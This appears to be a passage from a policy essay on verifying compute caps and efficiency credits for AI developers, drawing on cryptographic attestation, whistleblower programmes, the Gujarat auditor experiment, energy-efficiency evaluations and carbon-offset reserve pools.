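Cryptography can protect records from later changes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a proof of concept in which a platform runs a training job and signs a record of the data, settings and finished model. The record can contain hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. If a file changes, so does its hash. This kind of attestation is fairly cheap and discloses little information, but the signature only shows that the record hasn't changed since it was signed, not that it is complete.

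A zero-knowledge proof would show that a computer performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the data. According to *OVIG*, such proofs are still too resource-intensive and difficult for routine training of large models. Chips can also sign a description of the software they are running, which is more practical but depends on the security of the chip. In 2026, cryptography is therefore most useful for proving when a claim was made and that it has not changed since.

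### Why a credit exposes more than a cap

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups verification mechanisms into six layers. Three rely on technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use all six to verify compliance, but that it will probably be possible to circumvent the technological layers until research advances. Whistleblower programmes are the closest to ready.

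People are also the best source on what a developer would have done without a credit. An engineer may know that the company had decided to adopt a method before anyone mentioned credits, though a whistleblower can only report what the company planned. Scher suggests the American securities regulator's programme as a model, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

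Most ways of gaining more assurance also reveal more secrets. A War on the Rocks article points out that even a series of totals alone could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that better AI will later let rivals infer more from the same stored data. The article recommends separating the compliance finding from the information behind it, and letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. It treats this approach as unproven against a determined government.

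A crediting scheme requires developers to reveal more than a cap does, in return for a reward that some of them may not receive. To enforce a cap of 100 units, a regulator needs to know only whether a developer's use exceeded 100. To award a credit, it needs to know the amount used, and under a peer benchmark it needs that figure for every developer.

### Old figures, hidden gains and double claims

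Under a fixed base year, the most important figure is the baseline, and it usually comes from a time when nobody was checking. A power meter installed today can't measure last year's power use, and signing an old figure now proves only that it existed when it was signed. The auditor has to work from whatever bills, purchase records and saved code survive. If these are consistent with any baseline between 80 and 120 units, the regulator could set it at 80, so that the developer gains nothing from poor records. A developer that now needs 10 units would then receive 70 credits instead of up to 110. Collecting reliable figures before the scheme opens would help, but developers would then know which year to inflate.

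Developers can also choose when to reveal an efficiency gain. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing, and Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Baker and colleagues cover only work on thousands of chips over several months. A company could therefore make a discovery privately and announce it when credits are most valuable. Outside tests might reveal an unexplained improvement in its models, but not the cause. A signed ledger of the company's code, which Scher lists as an option for record-keeping, would partly address this. If credit for a method ran for a fixed period from its first appearance in the ledger, the company would gain nothing by waiting to announce it. The ledger wouldn't reveal a method the company had not yet written into its code.

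Several companies may also claim the same gain. Suppose a job uses 100 units of electricity. A new chip then halves the electricity needed per operation, the cloud provider saves 10% by cutting waste in the data centre, and the developer halves the number of operations. The job now uses 22.5 units, a saving of 77.5. If each company measures its own contribution against the original 100, the chip maker claims 50 units, the cloud provider 10 and the developer 50. Their claims total 110 units, more than the job used originally.

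The simplest solution is to let only one company claim credit for each job, preferably the one that the limit applies to. If that is the developer, it can pay more for better chips and cloud services, so chipmakers and cloud providers still benefit. Preventing a second claim would require a shared registry. For international trades in carbon credits, the Paris Agreement requires the selling country to add the reduction back to its own emissions account. An AI scheme that crossed borders would need a similar rule.

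### When companies pay their own auditors

Most of the evidence above would reach the regulator through an auditor. Carbon markets generally let project developers choose and pay the firms that check their claims, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this incentive matters in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

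Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

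The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

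At the end of the second year, the engineers also checked factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

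The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the drop wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest people. Factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

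An AI regulator could adopt all four changes for claims about compute used and performance reached. It would need auditors who understand frontier training and don't depend on the companies for other work, and there may not be many. Random assignment would also expose each developer's secrets to auditors who later worked for its rivals.

The repeat checks transfer least well to AI. The Gujarat engineers could return to the same chimney and take another reading. An auditor checking an AI developer can recount chip-hours or retest a saved model, but cannot measure what the developer would have done without a credit. Paying auditors for accuracy has the same problem, because the regulator has no true figure to compare with their estimates.

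### Predicted and measured savings

An honest, independent auditor can still be wrong if the audit relies on a prediction. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram, 2018) tested such predictions in an experimental evaluation of the largest American home energy-efficiency programme. The programme used engineering models to predict the energy savings from improvements such as insulation. The researchers compared those predictions with energy use in a sample of about 30,000 Michigan households.

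The predicted savings were more than three times the actual savings, according to the abstract on the *Michael Greenstone* page of EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. The improvements also cost about twice the value of the energy they saved. The researchers found no evidence of significantly higher indoor temperatures, which would have suggested that households had spent some of the savings on extra heating. The Michigan programme seems to have done unusually badly, as other home-efficiency programmes have often achieved between half and three-quarters of the predicted savings.

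In a programme like Michigan's, a regulator that credited predicted savings would issue at least three credits for every unit actually saved. AI developers also predict savings, by extrapolating from small experiments to full training runs. The regulator should therefore wait for the full run and base credits on the compute it actually used. This removes errors in predicting the new method's compute, but the regulator must still estimate how much the old method would have used.

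### What to do about the remaining doubt

How much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. According to War on the Rocks, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. The two sides couldn't agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. A regulator could likewise leave out efficiency gains it can't verify, or credit them with some protection against error.

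The obvious protection against crediting savings that would have happened anyway is a discount. If the regulator thinks only 30% of savings are additional, it can issue 0.3 credits for each unit saved. However, a discount changes which savings happen. Suppose ten developers outside the cap each have a research programme that would save 20 units of compute, worth $20 million. Seven of the programmes would go ahead without credits. The other three would cost $21 million, $22.5 million and $24 million, so they need credits to go ahead. Each credit sells for $250,000.

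| Credits per unit saved | Programmes that go ahead | Additional saving | Credits issued | Over-crediting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 20 | 48 | 28 |
| 0.125 | 7 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

With full credit, 30% of the savings are additional, so discounting credits to 0.3 of their full value looks correct. But that discount makes two of the three additional programmes unprofitable. Only an eighth of the remaining savings are then additional, and discounting credits to match that share makes the last additional programme unprofitable too. Discounting weakens the limit less, by 17.5 extra units instead of 140, but it ends the savings the scheme was meant to encourage and still rewards the others.

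A reserve pool is more like insurance. The regulator holds back part of every award and cancels credits from the pool if it later finds that some savings weren't real. The pool works when failures are rare and unrelated. California's carbon market has one for forest projects, in case trees burn. Grayson Badgley and colleagues estimated in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022) that fires in the scheme's first decade had used up at least 95% of the credits meant to cover a century of fires.

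Errors in an AI scheme would be even more correlated, because one wrong estimate of the field's progress would inflate every developer's credit. In the trend example, assuming a yearly gain of 2.5 when the actual gain was 3 produced a credit of 6 units instead of 1.1. The pool would have had to hold back more than 80% of all credits to cover that error.

The regulator could also correct its mistakes later by reducing a developer's future allowance. If it wrongly gives a developer 10 units this year and takes back 10 units two years later, total operations are the same as if it had made no mistake. If methods have become nine times as efficient by then, the developer loses nine times as much effective compute as it gained. But taking back the units does nothing about a dangerous model the developer has already trained, and the developer might have gone out of business before the regulator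 can reduce its allowance.

Liability gives someone a reason to prevent errors. If California's regulator invalidates offset credits that a company has already used, the company must replace them, so buyers have a reason to check what they buy. Making the seller liable is more direct, but it only works if the seller can afford to pay. In Gujarat, the regulator sometimes made factories post a bank guarantee against future violations, and an AI regulator could ask for a similar guarantee before issuing credits. Liability works best for false statements about compute or performance, which later evidence can disprove. It works much less well for claims about what would have happened otherwise, because a court couldn't observe that either.

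The regulator could instead cap compute without granting credits. It would then only have to check whether each developer stayed within its limit. It could start with provider records and inspections, and wouldn't need an agreed performance test, an old training recipe or an opinion about what the developer would otherwise have done.
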